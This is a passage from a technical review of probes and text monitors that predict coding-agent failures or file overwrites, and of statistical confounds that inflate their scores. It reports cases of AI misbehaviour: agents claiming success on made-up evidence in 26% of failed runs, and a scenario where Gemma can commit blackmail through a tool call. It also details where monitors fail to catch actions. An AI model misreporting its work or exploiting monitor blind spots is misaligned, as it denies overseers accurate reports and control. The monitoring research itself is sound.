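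AUROC = q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2.

The value of q would have to be about 0.45 to match Laguna-XS.2's 0.73 on Verified, and about 0.66 to match Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 0.83. Silva and colleagues do not report q.

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) covers the same Laguna model on the same tasks and allows a rough estimate. The study tested the program after every step of each run and found that agents start editing late. Laguna-XS.2 solved 56% of the Verified tasks. In runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit to the source code came at a median of step 36, and in 70% of these runs that edit was already correct. Solved runs ended at a median of step 95.

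Suppose that 56 of 100 runs become correct at the first edit, 38% of the way through, and stay correct, and the other 44 never become correct. If the failed runs are as long as the solved ones and first edit at the same point, q is 0.58 and the detector scores 0.79. If the failed runs are twice as long but start editing at the same step, q is 0.35 and the detector scores 0.67. The probe's 0.73 lies between these two scores. Cim and colleagues used a different scaffold, OpenHands, so the real value for Silva and colleagues' runs may fall outside this range. But an edit detector could plausibly account for most or all of the Laguna result. The higher score for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is harder to reach by detecting edits. It is still possible, because the model's median run on Verified contained just one edit.

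None of the published controls can rule out that the probe only detects whether the model has edited something. Shuffling the labels cannot, for the reason given above. The peak in the middle layers doesn't rule it out either, because a model also has to process its context to represent that it has made an edit. Silva and colleagues found that probes keep much of their score on the other benchmark, but an edit detector would too.

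The parsing probe's score on Verified, only 0.57 to 0.59, counts against a pure edit detector. If nearly all original programs parse, broken code appears only after an edit, so detecting edits should also help the parsing probe. Either edits are hard to detect from the activations, or many of the projects already contained files that did not parse.

This would be easy to check by recomputing the AUROC using only positions after the first edit, since Silva and colleagues have published their runs. Until someone does, the AUROC of 0.83 shows that activations carry information related to correctness, but not how much of that information concerns the code. The distinction matters a lot for a monitor, because the scaffold can detect without a probe whether the agent has changed a file.

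### Reading the next command

Choosing examples more carefully can remove such cues before the probe is fitted. Sarfati did this for the company Goodfire in *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, after a first attempt showed the need for it. The aim was to predict whether an agent's next command would change or delete a file that had existed before the run. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, working on SWE-bench Verified tasks with a shell and a separate editing tool. The first probe predicted overwrites with an AUROC of 0.98, but the agent had made 561 of its 579 overwrites with the editing tool, and a score based only on which tool came next reached 0.96.

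Sarfati then removed the editing tool and collected 300 new runs with 7,914 shell commands. The agent's task was to fix the issue in 200 runs and to investigate it without changing existing files in the other 100. A program compared the files before and after every command and identified 546 overwrites. About nine in ten were short Python scripts, but only 13% of the agent's Python commands overwrote anything, so the use of Python alone is weak evidence of an overwrite.

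Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type from another run, at a similar step and with a similar prompt length. The probe read 4,096 activations at the token that opens the tool call, before the model had written the tool's name or any of the command. Sarfati chose the layer and the penalty on eight repositories and tested the probe once on four others. On 350 matched commands, the AUROC was 0.986 (95% interval 0.974 to 0.996), and the probe scored the overwrite higher than its partner in 97.7% of the pairs.

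Tests of rival explanations gave much lower scores. A score based on the step, the prompt length and whether the model had written any reasoning reached 0.58. A probe that Sarfati had trained only to distinguish Python from other commands reached 0.65. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.49. When Sarfati shuffled the activations instead, two of ten repetitions scored 0.63 and 0.64, which shows how much results can vary by chance on 350 examples.

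The probe outperformed monitors that read the agent's text. On more than half of the matched test commands, the model wrote no reasoning before the call, so a text monitor had nothing to read, while the probe still scored 0.978. On the 156 commands with reasoning, the probe scored 0.994, while a Claude Sonnet 5 judge and a simple word-count classifier each scored 0.893.

Sarfati set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of the overwrites in the training repositories. In the test repositories, the probe caught 166 of 177 overwrites and flagged 5 of the 175 harmless partners. Most of the missed overwrites were indirect. In one example, the agent ran a script that it had written to a temporary folder several turns earlier. Most of the false alarms were attempted edits that failed. The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files that the agent had created, which were labeled harmless. Its score evidently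 tracks attempts to edit existing files more closely than the effects on the disk.

In the investigation runs, the probe flagged 10 of 600 commands, or 1.7%. These runs averaged 21 commands each, so if the false alarms were independent, about 30% of the runs would have at least one. Fewer would if the alarms cluster. The warning also comes late, leaving time to block a command but not to change the course of the run. On commands with enough reasoning before them, a similar probe's performance fell from 0.96 one token before its usual position to 0.77 sixteen tokens before.

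A larger gap is that the agent never overwrote a file against instructions in the 4,974 commands across both collections of investigation runs. The 0.986 is therefore based only on permitted overwrites, and nobody knows whether the probe would detect a forbidden one.

### Situation or action

Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of detecting a harmful action before the model produces it in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, and none worked as a reliable monitor.

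The first direction tested in the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original (AUROC 1.000). But it failed as a warning, crossing its threshold in none of the 143 contexts examined just before the model's turn and in none of the 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they wrote the unsafe beginning of an answer themselves and fitted probes at its last token. Probes identified the prompt's topic area almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained probes on one topic area and tested them on another, they found no gain in five of six combinations.

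The last test used Gemma-3-27B-IT in a scenario where the model can commit blackmail through a tool call. Fomin and colleagues measured its activations along directions for emotion concepts. The readings made sense, but in two versions of the scenario that began identically, the activations were indistinguishable until the first word that differed, because a model that has received the same tokens computes the same activations. If two runs share a prefix and random sampling later leads one to success and the other to failure, a probe reading the shared prefix can only estimate the odds of each outcome. Fomin and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing its activations along the emotion directions. The effect looked less specific to emotion when they compared it with the effect of directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

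The two studies are compatible because Sarfati predicted a common, concrete event a few tokens away and compared it with similar commands, whereas Fomin and colleagues looked for unsafe behaviour that the model might or might not produce. Sarfati matched examples by step and type of command, but not by how far the agent had got with the bug. An agent that has found the faulty line is in a different situation from one that is still looking, and is more likely to edit. The false alarms on failed edits suggest that the probe detects something close to the action itself, but they do not fully distinguish this from readiness to edit.

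Even if this probe detected overwrites perfectly, it would not predict whether a run will fail. Of the 200 issue-fixing runs, 192 contained at least one overwrite, so the probe would raise an alarm in nearly all of them, whether or not the fix was correct.

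## Testing whether the score is about the run or the task

A failure monitor can reach a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks. Agents fail hard tasks more often, so a score that is high for every run of a hard task ranks most failed runs above most successful ones, even if it contains no information about how a particular run is going. Keeping all runs of a task on one side of the training and test split stops a probe from memorising individual tasks, but it does not solve this problem. Hard tasks may share features, such as a long issue text or an awkward repository, that a probe can learn from the training tasks.

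### Counting pairs in two Django tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python web framework. One agent attempted two Verified tasks ten times each, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A score equal to each task's failure rate would be 0.1 for all ten runs of django-10914 and 0.9 for all ten runs of django-10973. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

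| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |

The score ranks 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.90. On the 18 pairs from the same task it ranks 9 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. An operator watching another attempt at django-10973 would learn from this score that the agent usually fails the task, but not whether this attempt is an exception.

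The 0.90 is the pooled AUROC, which uses every pair. The within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the same model attempted the same task:

A_within = Σᵤ PᵤNᵤAᵤ / Σᵤ PᵤNᵤ.

Here u stands for one task attempted by one model, Pᵤ and Nᵤ are the numbers of failed and successful runs, and Aᵤ is the AUROC among those runs. Tasks that the model always solves or always fails drop out because they have no pairs of one failed and one successful run. A run-blind predictor, meaning a score computed without looking at the run, gets exactly 0.5 on this measure if it gives all runs of a task the same value.

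The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the within-task AUROC and the AUROC on all other pairs:

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross, where w = Σᵤ PᵤNᵤ / (Σᵤ Pᵤ × Σᵤ Nᵤ).

The weight w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the Django example w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

With more tasks, w gets very small. If each of 500 tasks had five failures and five successes, w would be 500 × 25 / (2,500 × 2,500) = 0.002. Real collections have even lower values, because many tasks have only one outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was 0.00068 for the Laguna-XS.2 runs on Verified and between 0.00003 and 0.00025 in their other collections. If a monitor went from guessing to ranking every same-task pair in the Laguna runs correctly, and nothing changed on the other pairs, its pooled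 AUROC would rise by only 0.00034.

If each task has only one run, w is zero. In that case, even a very high pooled AUROC can't show on its own that a score contains any information about the individual attempt, as Bulut points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026).

### How well run-blind predictors do

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how much of a typical score could come from the task by comparing run-blind predictors with predictors that used the opening turns of the run. The latter used the text and simple features of the agent's behaviour, such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools, but not activations.

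They did this on three collections of runs. The first has 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models, and the second has 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands. The third has 6,834 runs by 17 models on LiveClawBench, a benchmark of 134 agent tasks in ten domains.

| Collection | Basis of the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | failure rate of the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |
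| SWE-agent | issue text and repository | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| SWE-agent | first five turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| OpenHands | failure rate of the task | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| OpenHands | issue text and repository | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| OpenHands | first two to twenty turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | difficulty tier and domain | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | opening turns | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

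The failure rates come from the same model's attempts at each task, so they are available only for tasks it has already tried several times. The LiveClawBench labels are available before any run because the benchmark's makers assigned them. These labels give every attempt at a task the same score, yet they have a higher pooled AUROC than the predictor that uses the run. Anyone choosing between the two by pooled AUROC would therefore choose the labels.

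On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also measured how much a run helps predict failure once the task's history is known. Predictions from the failure rate of the model's other attempts at the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 from the complete run and 0.923 from both together. The complete run therefore added only 0.029, and an early monitor sees only part of the run.

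Researchers who score a run by its task's failure rate usually leave out that run's own outcome, which distorts comparisons within the task. In django-10914, one of ten runs failed. That run scores 0 because the other nine succeeded, while each successful run scores 1/9 because the other nine include the failure. Bulut shows that this arithmetic always ranks failed runs below successful ones from the same task, so the score's within-task AUROC is exactly 0. In the Django example, leaving out each run's own outcome would also reduce the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81. With hundreds of tasks, the effect on the pooled AUROC is negligible, but for comparisons within a task, researchers have to use the ordinary failure rate, which includes every run.

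For a new task there are no earlier runs to count. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted success on such tasks with a model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(θ − β),

where θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty and σ is the same squeezing function that a probe uses. An agent of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. They estimated both quantities from public leaderboard results, then fitted a linear formula that predicts β from a description of the task. The description consisted of a language model's ratings, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs, and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text.

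Predictions from ratings of the issue text, the developers' solution and the tests reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified tasks held out from the fitting. An operator couldn't quite reach that figure, because they wouldn't have the solution or the tests. With ratings of the issue text alone, the AUROC was 0.786. Predictions were weaker on SWE-bench Pro, which wasn't used in the fitting, and the best AUROC there was 0.696.

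These numbers are also higher than we should expect from a monitor for a single model, because the pairs mix strong and weak agents. Ge and colleagues got 0.718 on Verified from each agent's average success rate, with no information about the task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) explain in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that a score that gives all tasks the same difficulty still orders a pair correctly whenever the successful agent is the more able one. Such a score gave 0.715 in their data, which covers 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. The issue text in *Agent Psychometrics* therefore raises the result only from 0.718 to 0.786, which is consistent with the modest 0.60 and 0.62 for issue text and repository in the table above.

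In all these studies, "difficulty" means only how often agents fail a task. A task therefore counts as difficult if its tests reject correct patches, so a probe that detects difficult tasks may partly be detecting bad tests.

### Within-task results for probes

A probe might still detect information in the activations that isn't visible in the agent's text and behaviour. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by fitting probes to predict the final outcome of the Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had recorded. They used four checkpoints in the first ten turns and four layers, giving 16 combinations per model. They counted turns from the start because a checkpoint such as "a quarter of the way through" depends on the run's final length, which is unknown while the run is in progress.

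The mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. When many probes are tested, some will look good by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After correction, one Qwen combination (0.551) and no Laguna combinations scored significantly above 0.5.

These results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.83 that Silva and colleagues reported for the same runs. Their probes predicted whether the current program was correct at points throughout the run, whereas the later study's probes predicted the final outcome within the first ten turns. There may be no new code to judge that early, since Cim and colleagues found that Laguna-XS.2 starts editing late. After turn 1, two attempts at the same task differ only in one sampled response, and it would be surprising if that response usually decided the outcome.

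Silva and colleagues do not report a within-task figure for their own probes, though they could compute one from their ten attempts per task. They would have to use only positions after the first edit, because a probe that merely detects edits would also score above 0.5 within tasks.

### Length and repository

Activations encode the repository and the length of the run very well, and either could help a probe in the pooled comparison. If agents fail more often in some repositories than in others, a probe that identifies the repository can apply that repository's failure rate to new tasks from it. Holding out whole repositories, as Sarfati did for file overwrites, prevents this.

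To compare the probes with length alone, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a predictor from the token position, its logarithm and the turn count. At every checkpoint on the Laguna runs, this predictor had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe.

| Checkpoint | Lead of the three length features in pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.071 |
| Turn 3 | 0.093 |
| Turn 5 | 0.055 |
| Turn 10 | 0.029 |

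Within tasks, the same three numbers scored 0.502 to 0.503. At a fixed turn, the turn count is the same for every run, so only the token position can vary. After one turn, the token position is the length of the prompt plus one response, and the prompt is the same for all attempts at a task. The length features therefore mostly reflect which task the agent is working on.

The activations encode length almost perfectly, so in principle a probe could have matched the three features. It probably did worse because it had to fit 2,048 weights on a few hundred tasks at most, and learned chance patterns in the training data along with the useful signal.

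Length is also misleading when researchers compare complete runs. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the Verified tasks. For a given agent, failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, but the relationship reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. The first comparison mixes easy tasks with hard ones, which take longer and fail more often, while the second mixes agents of different ability and style. One of their examples shows that runs of similar length can have different outcomes. Two models in the same scaffold took 37 and 36 actions on django-15863, but Claude 4 Sonnet made a single edit and solved the task, while GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

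### How much the probe result rules out

The probe result covers two open-weight models and at most the first ten turns of each run. The median Verified run has 55 steps for Laguna-XS.2 and 39 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that text and behaviour gave stronger within-task signals later in some runs, so the activations may also become more informative later.

For Laguna-XS.2, the 16,000-token cutoff may have removed much of the data, because the median run in the whole collection is more than twice that long. It removed the long runs, in which an agent might have got stuck and a monitor would be most useful.

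The data also cannot exclude a small effect. On the Laguna runs, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. At the usual 5% level, a test with that standard error has an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of about 0.554 (0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193), and a better chance of detecting a higher one. It could easily have missed a value of 0.53. A monitor that orders 53% of same-task pairs correctly would be of little practical use, but it is still more accurate to call the within-task effect weak than absent.

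### Recognising the model

When a dataset contains runs from several models, a score's accuracy can also come partly from differences between the models. Shi and Assunção (2026) examined this in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, using 3,492 Verified runs by seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini. Each model attempted each task once. Their predictors used only the text of the run, without the issue or the model's name. Most were logistic regressions on word frequencies, and a few used a small fine-tuned language model.

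They compared these predictors with two scores computed without data from the run itself. The first was the share of 16 other models that failed the task, and the second was the running model's overall failure rate. The results below cover the 2,840 runs still in progress at step 20. "Same task" refers to runs by two different models on one task, since no model tried a task twice.

| Score | Pooled | Same task | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
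|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model identity | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Text of the last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Text of all steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The last two columns suggest that the same-task scores of 0.60 and 0.61 are not evidence about the run. A score that tracks only the strength of the model will be right whenever the weaker of two models fails and wrong whenever the stronger one fails. The text predictors show a milder form of this pattern, apparently because the models write differently enough for a word count to distinguish them.

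The predictors may have had some information about the run despite the 0.42 in the last column, because a stronger tendency to recognise the model could hide it. Shi and Assunção therefore tested whether adding a predictor's score to the model's identity helps to pick out the failed run on a task. It did not help in any of 18 set-ups. For the predictor that read all the steps, the same-task AUROC changed by −0.011 (95% interval −0.024 to 0.002). When they added the score to both difficulty and model identity, the pooled AUROC changed by −0.001.

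This study used no activations, one scaffold and fairly simple predictors, so a probe or a strong language model might do better. It made only one attempt per model and task, so it can't distinguish an unlucky run from a task the model can't solve. It is also not fully independent of the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. Wesley Assunção is an author of both, and both teams work at North Carolina State University, as does Mehtiyev.

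### The same test on reasoning problems

Bulut found the same problem in probes of models doing maths. One published probe had predicted from the first four tokens of an answer whether it would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84, but the experiment used only one answer per problem. Bulut rebuilt it with a public dataset in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered each of 128 problems 256 times.

The rebuilt probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849 at the fourth token, very close to the original result. On the 22 problems with enough answers of both kinds, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and this stayed near chance at all ten positions up to token 512. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and to about 0.55 after that. Bulut attributes the drop to a trace of the question in the first few activations, which fades as the model writes.

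That probe was fitted to pooled data, so it might have missed a signal present only within problems. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before fitting, and the within-problem AUROC rose to at most 0.556. Separate probes for each problem worked well on only three of the 22, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. Those three problems contained 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had skipped its reasoning. An early probe can evidently catch a distinctive kind of failure, but averaging over all problems hides this success. It is unknown whether coding agents have similar failures that are detectable from the start.

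The model in this experiment is small. Bulut also replayed its answers through a compressed version that agreed with the recorded tokens about 91% of the time, which may have lost some fine detail in the activations. Still, *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar sharp drop across several models and benchmarks when correctness predictors rank answers to the same question.

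More than one group has found the measurement problem, in more than one domain, so it is well established. Only one study, of two models, supports the narrower claim that a coding agent's early activations contain little information about the individual run.

### Uses for a difficulty signal

Before a run starts, even a score that measures only task difficulty can help an operator choose a stronger model, ask for a clearer issue text or leave the task to a person. In the runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed, 12.4% of all computation went into 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in simulations that spending a fixed budget on the more promising tasks solved more of them than stopping runs early did.

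Benchmark designers can use difficulty estimates to calibrate new tasks without paying for full evaluations, which Ge and colleagues put at $350 to $500 per agent on Verified. The same estimates can identify training tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, since it learns little from the others. They can also expose faulty tasks. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that if agents keep failing a task that is estimated to be easy, designers should check whether it is solvable and whether the grader works. The estimates are still rough. Their rank correlation with measured difficulty was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on new ones, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

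A probe could estimate a task's difficulty from the prompt alone, before the agent runs its first command. In that case, it should be compared with other ways of estimating difficulty, and the operator shouldn't treat a high score as a reason to stop one attempt and start another at the same task.

### Numbers a probe paper should report

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend reporting the within-task AUROC and w next to the pooled score, and Shi and Assunção add comparisons with run-blind scores. The following list draws on these recommendations and the other problems described above.

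1. The pooled and within-task AUROC from the same predictions, at checkpoints that a live monitor could use.
2. The number of tasks with both outcomes, the number of same-task pairs, and w.
3. A confidence interval calculated by resampling whole tasks, and the smallest effect that the data could have detected.
4. The pooled AUROC of run-blind scores based on the task's failure rate in other runs and on the issue text. If there are several models, a score based on the model's identity as well.
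5. The pooled and within-task AUROC of a predictor that uses only the length of the prefix.
6. The probe's AUROC on repositories that contributed nothing to the fitting.
7. The number of runs missing at each checkpoint, separated into those that had already ended and those that the researchers excluded, for example because of their length.
8. The spread of the AUROC across tasks, since a few tasks with very visible failures can disappear in the average.
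9. For labels that describe the current program, the within-task AUROC using only positions after the first edit.

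## How early a warning can come

Lead time, the number of steps between an alarm and the event it should precede, is separate from accuracy. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at step 12 of a 60-step run, and a test first fails at step 30. A monitor that flags the run at step 58 correctly predicts failure but saves the operator only two steps. Even if all its alarms came this late, its AUROC would be 1 as long as it scored every failed run above every successful one.

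Lead time also depends on which event it is measured from. An alarm at step 20 of the same run comes 40 steps before the end and ten steps before the failing test, but eight steps after the mistake. Stopping the run at the alarm would avoid two thirds of the steps, but it may be too late to rescue the run.

### When runs go wrong

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* describes a way to measure when an agent loses its chance of solving a task. The prefix value V is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from a given step with the steps it has left. To estimate V, the researchers restored the environment and the recorded messages to that step, then let the agent continue several times with new random choices. If 9 of 32 continuations pass the tests, the estimate of V is about 0.28.

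The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 Verified tasks eight times each. The researchers picked failed runs from tasks it had solved two to six times, because V has little room to fall on a task the agent almost never solves. They measured 47 such runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run.

The largest drop in V came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. The action at that step usually looked harmless. In one run on a task from matplotlib, a plotting library, V fell from 9/32 to 0/32 at step 6, when the agent ran a search and turned to the wrong class. The point of no return, from which V stayed below 0.15 with 95% confidence, came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

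Many failures have no clear turning point. In 30 of the 47 runs, V fell gradually, and no single drop made up half of the loss. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the step with the largest drop in only 28% of repetitions. The point of no return is therefore a more reliable reference for measuring lead time. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, had its largest drops at almost the same point, a median of 27% of the way through the run.

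People who read failed runs also place the mistake early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by 21 combinations of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted annotations marking the decisive error, the lock-in (the step after which the agent never recovered), and the first visible sign of failure, if any. Two people checked every run.

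| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The time to intervene is usually shorter than the difference between the table's two medians. Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and the lock-in was one step. About 39% of the errors left no step for recovery, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

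At step 2 of one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a folder that contained a code repository. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues placed the lock-in at step 6. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and the version-control program reported that it was not in a repository.

Both studies place the trouble in roughly the first third of the run, although they used different methods and benchmarks. The annotated steps are less certain than the measured ones. In the study that estimated V, four language models also marked the first mistake in each run, and V was then measured on both sides of 95 marked steps. V did not drop at 64 of them, or at five of ten steps that a human annotator had marked. Someone reading a run tends to notice a mistake at the step where it becomes visible, which may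 not be the step where the agent lost its chance of success.

### A text monitor with no lead time

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could use the gap between error and lock-in. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed its lock-in, using 2,659 prefixes from 600 runs, half of which had failed. 82% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but the median lead time before lock-in was zero, and the monitor flagged only 3.7 to 8.7% of failures in advance.

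The monitor missed most failures even after the lock-in. It caught 18.2% of failures when given only the task's name and 28.8% when given a summary of the requirements. The summary helped most when the agent had ignored a requirement, raising recall from 3% to 22%. For failures caused by the environment, recall rose only from 38% to 42%.

A probe would not have quite the same handicap, because it reads the activations of a model that has the whole task description in its context. But Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to information that the agent had and then ignored, forgot or misread. If the agent has misread a requirement, its activations may represent the work as correct. The agent's text is no more reliable, since in 26% of the failed runs the agent claimed success on made-up evidence, in most cases starting at or after the lock-in.

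Early alarms also risk stopping good runs. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, taking a median of five steps. A monitor could wait five steps after each suspicious action to see whether the agent corrects itself, but by then most failing runs would have locked into failure.

### The limit on early accuracy

Before the first step, all of an agent's attempts at a task have the same V. No monitor can tell which of them will fail, so the within-task AUROC is 0.5 and can rise only as the runs diverge.

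Suppose that at step 10, half of 100 attempts at a task have a 0.6 probability of success (V = 0.6), the other half have V = 0.4, and a monitor measures V exactly. Of the 50 runs that go on to fail, 30 come from the worse half and 20 from the better half. Of the 50 that succeed, 20 come from the worse half and 30 from the better half. Pairing each failure with each success gives 2,500 pairs. The monitor ranks 900 correctly and 400 incorrectly, and the other 1,200 are ties, which count half. Its within-task AUROC is (900 + 600) / 2,500 = 0.60, and no monitor could do better at that step. If the two halves had V = 0.9 and V = 0.1, the same calculation would give 0.90.

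An AUROC near 0.5 early in a run can therefore mean that the monitor is poor or that the outcome is not yet determined. Estimates of V could show which it is, but researchers would need them for successful runs as well as failed ones, and the curves in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* cover only failed runs.

### Predicting later versions of the program

Silva and colleagues tested how far ahead activations carry information about the program. For each distance k up to 50, they fitted a separate probe to predict a property of the program k steps later from the activations at one step. To use the same positions at every distance, they left out the last 50 steps of each run, which also removed every run of 50 steps or fewer. These are the approximate AUROCs for full correctness with Laguna-XS.2.

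| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Most of the fall in AUROC occurs within the first 25 steps, after which the curve flattens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B shows the same pattern. Because the cut removed so many runs, Silva and colleagues repeated the analysis for distances up to 15 steps, which kept 90 to 99% of the runs. The AUROC again declined with distance. They conclude that the model represents its edits up to about 25 steps before it makes them, and call this distance the latent programming horizon.

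These results may have a simpler explanation, which is that the program often doesn't change over the next 25 steps. A label changes only when the agent edits the code, and the median run contains two edits. If an agent fixes the bug at step 30 and spends the next 30 steps testing, a probe at step 31 can "predict" the program at step 56 from the current one. The distance k is measured to the step at which the program is examined, but the edit that produced that program may come much sooner or have already happened.

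We can calculate how well a probe with no foresight would do. Suppose that its score depends only on whether the current program is correct, and that it detects this with an AUROC of A₀. Let a be the share of positions with a correct program k steps later where the program is already correct now. Let b be the same share for positions with an incorrect program k steps later. A pair of positions is informative only if their current programs differ, and counting those pairs gives

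A_k = 0.5 + (a − b)(A₀ − 0.5).

On Verified, A₀ is 0.77, so a − b has to be about 0.19 to produce the 0.55 at 25 steps. If agents rarely break correct code, b is close to zero, and only about a fifth of the programs that are correct 25 steps later would need to be correct already. On Pro, a − b would have to be about 0.47, a much stronger requirement, so persistence alone may not explain that result.

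Task difficulty could explain the rest. A probe that detects easy tasks has an advantage at any distance, because a task's difficulty does not change during the run, whereas the advantage from persistence fades as the agent makes more edits. Together, the two effects would produce a steep fall and then a plateau above chance, as Silva and colleagues found. Their plateau of 0.60 on Pro is also no higher than the pooled AUROC that predictors based on the issue text and repository reach on other collections.

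The selection of positions may have raised even the scores at distance zero. No run was longer than 100 steps, so leaving out the last 50 keeps only positions in the first 50. A larger share of these come before the first edit, which would favour a probe that only detects edits. This could explain why Laguna-XS.2 scores 0.77 and 0.82 here but 0.73 on both benchmarks in the main experiment, although Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to the different test set.

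This explanation is an inference from the design of the experiment. The published checks (shuffled labels, a split by task, and transfer between benchmarks) do not settle it, because none of them removes the effect of persistence or difficulty. A better test, which Silva and colleagues' data would allow, would compare attempts at the same task, at the same step, in which the program is still incorrect. The probe would have to pick out the attempts in which the program is correct 25 steps later. Every attempt should include an edit within those 25 steps, or the probe could succeed by detecting which agents are about to edit. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would be good evidence that the model's activations encode information about the quality of its future edits.

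Probes can probably anticipate some actions shortly before they happen. Sarfati's probe detected an overwrite before the model had written the command, so activations carry information about the agent's next action. This result doesn't establish whether they also indicate that an edit many steps away will be correct.

### Checkpoints that reveal the length of the run

A predictor can appear to give an earlier warning than it does if researchers test it at a fixed fraction of each run. If it reads the first 25% of every run, it gets 10 steps of a 40-step run and 25 steps of a 100-step run, so it can infer the run's final length from the number of steps it sees. Knowing the length helps it predict failure, because agents that use up all their allowed steps usually fail.

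Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-agent runs. They rebuilt the monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces*, which summarises a run as a sequence of states, and tried it with several kinds of checkpoint.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First 25% of the run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, similar on average | 0.566 |
| A fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Only the final length of the run | 0.614 |

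The fractional checkpoint roughly doubled the predictor's margin over chance. Final length alone did better than either checkpoint that a live monitor could use. The same caution applies to the finding that V drops 28% of the way through a run. That point can be located only after the run has ended, so an operator cannot set a monitor to read there.

### Later turns and stronger models

Predictions improve as more of the run is read, at least for some agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested predictors based on text and behaviour at successive points in SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models. They compared these points on the same 63,657 runs, all of which lasted at least ten turns, because runs that end early drop out of later checkpoints and would distort the comparison. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. It was 0.653 after 20 turns among runs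 that lasted at least that long, but this is a different and smaller set of runs.

They also trained a predictor specifically to rank attempts at the same task. It reached only 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five, so the training objective does not explain much of the early weakness.

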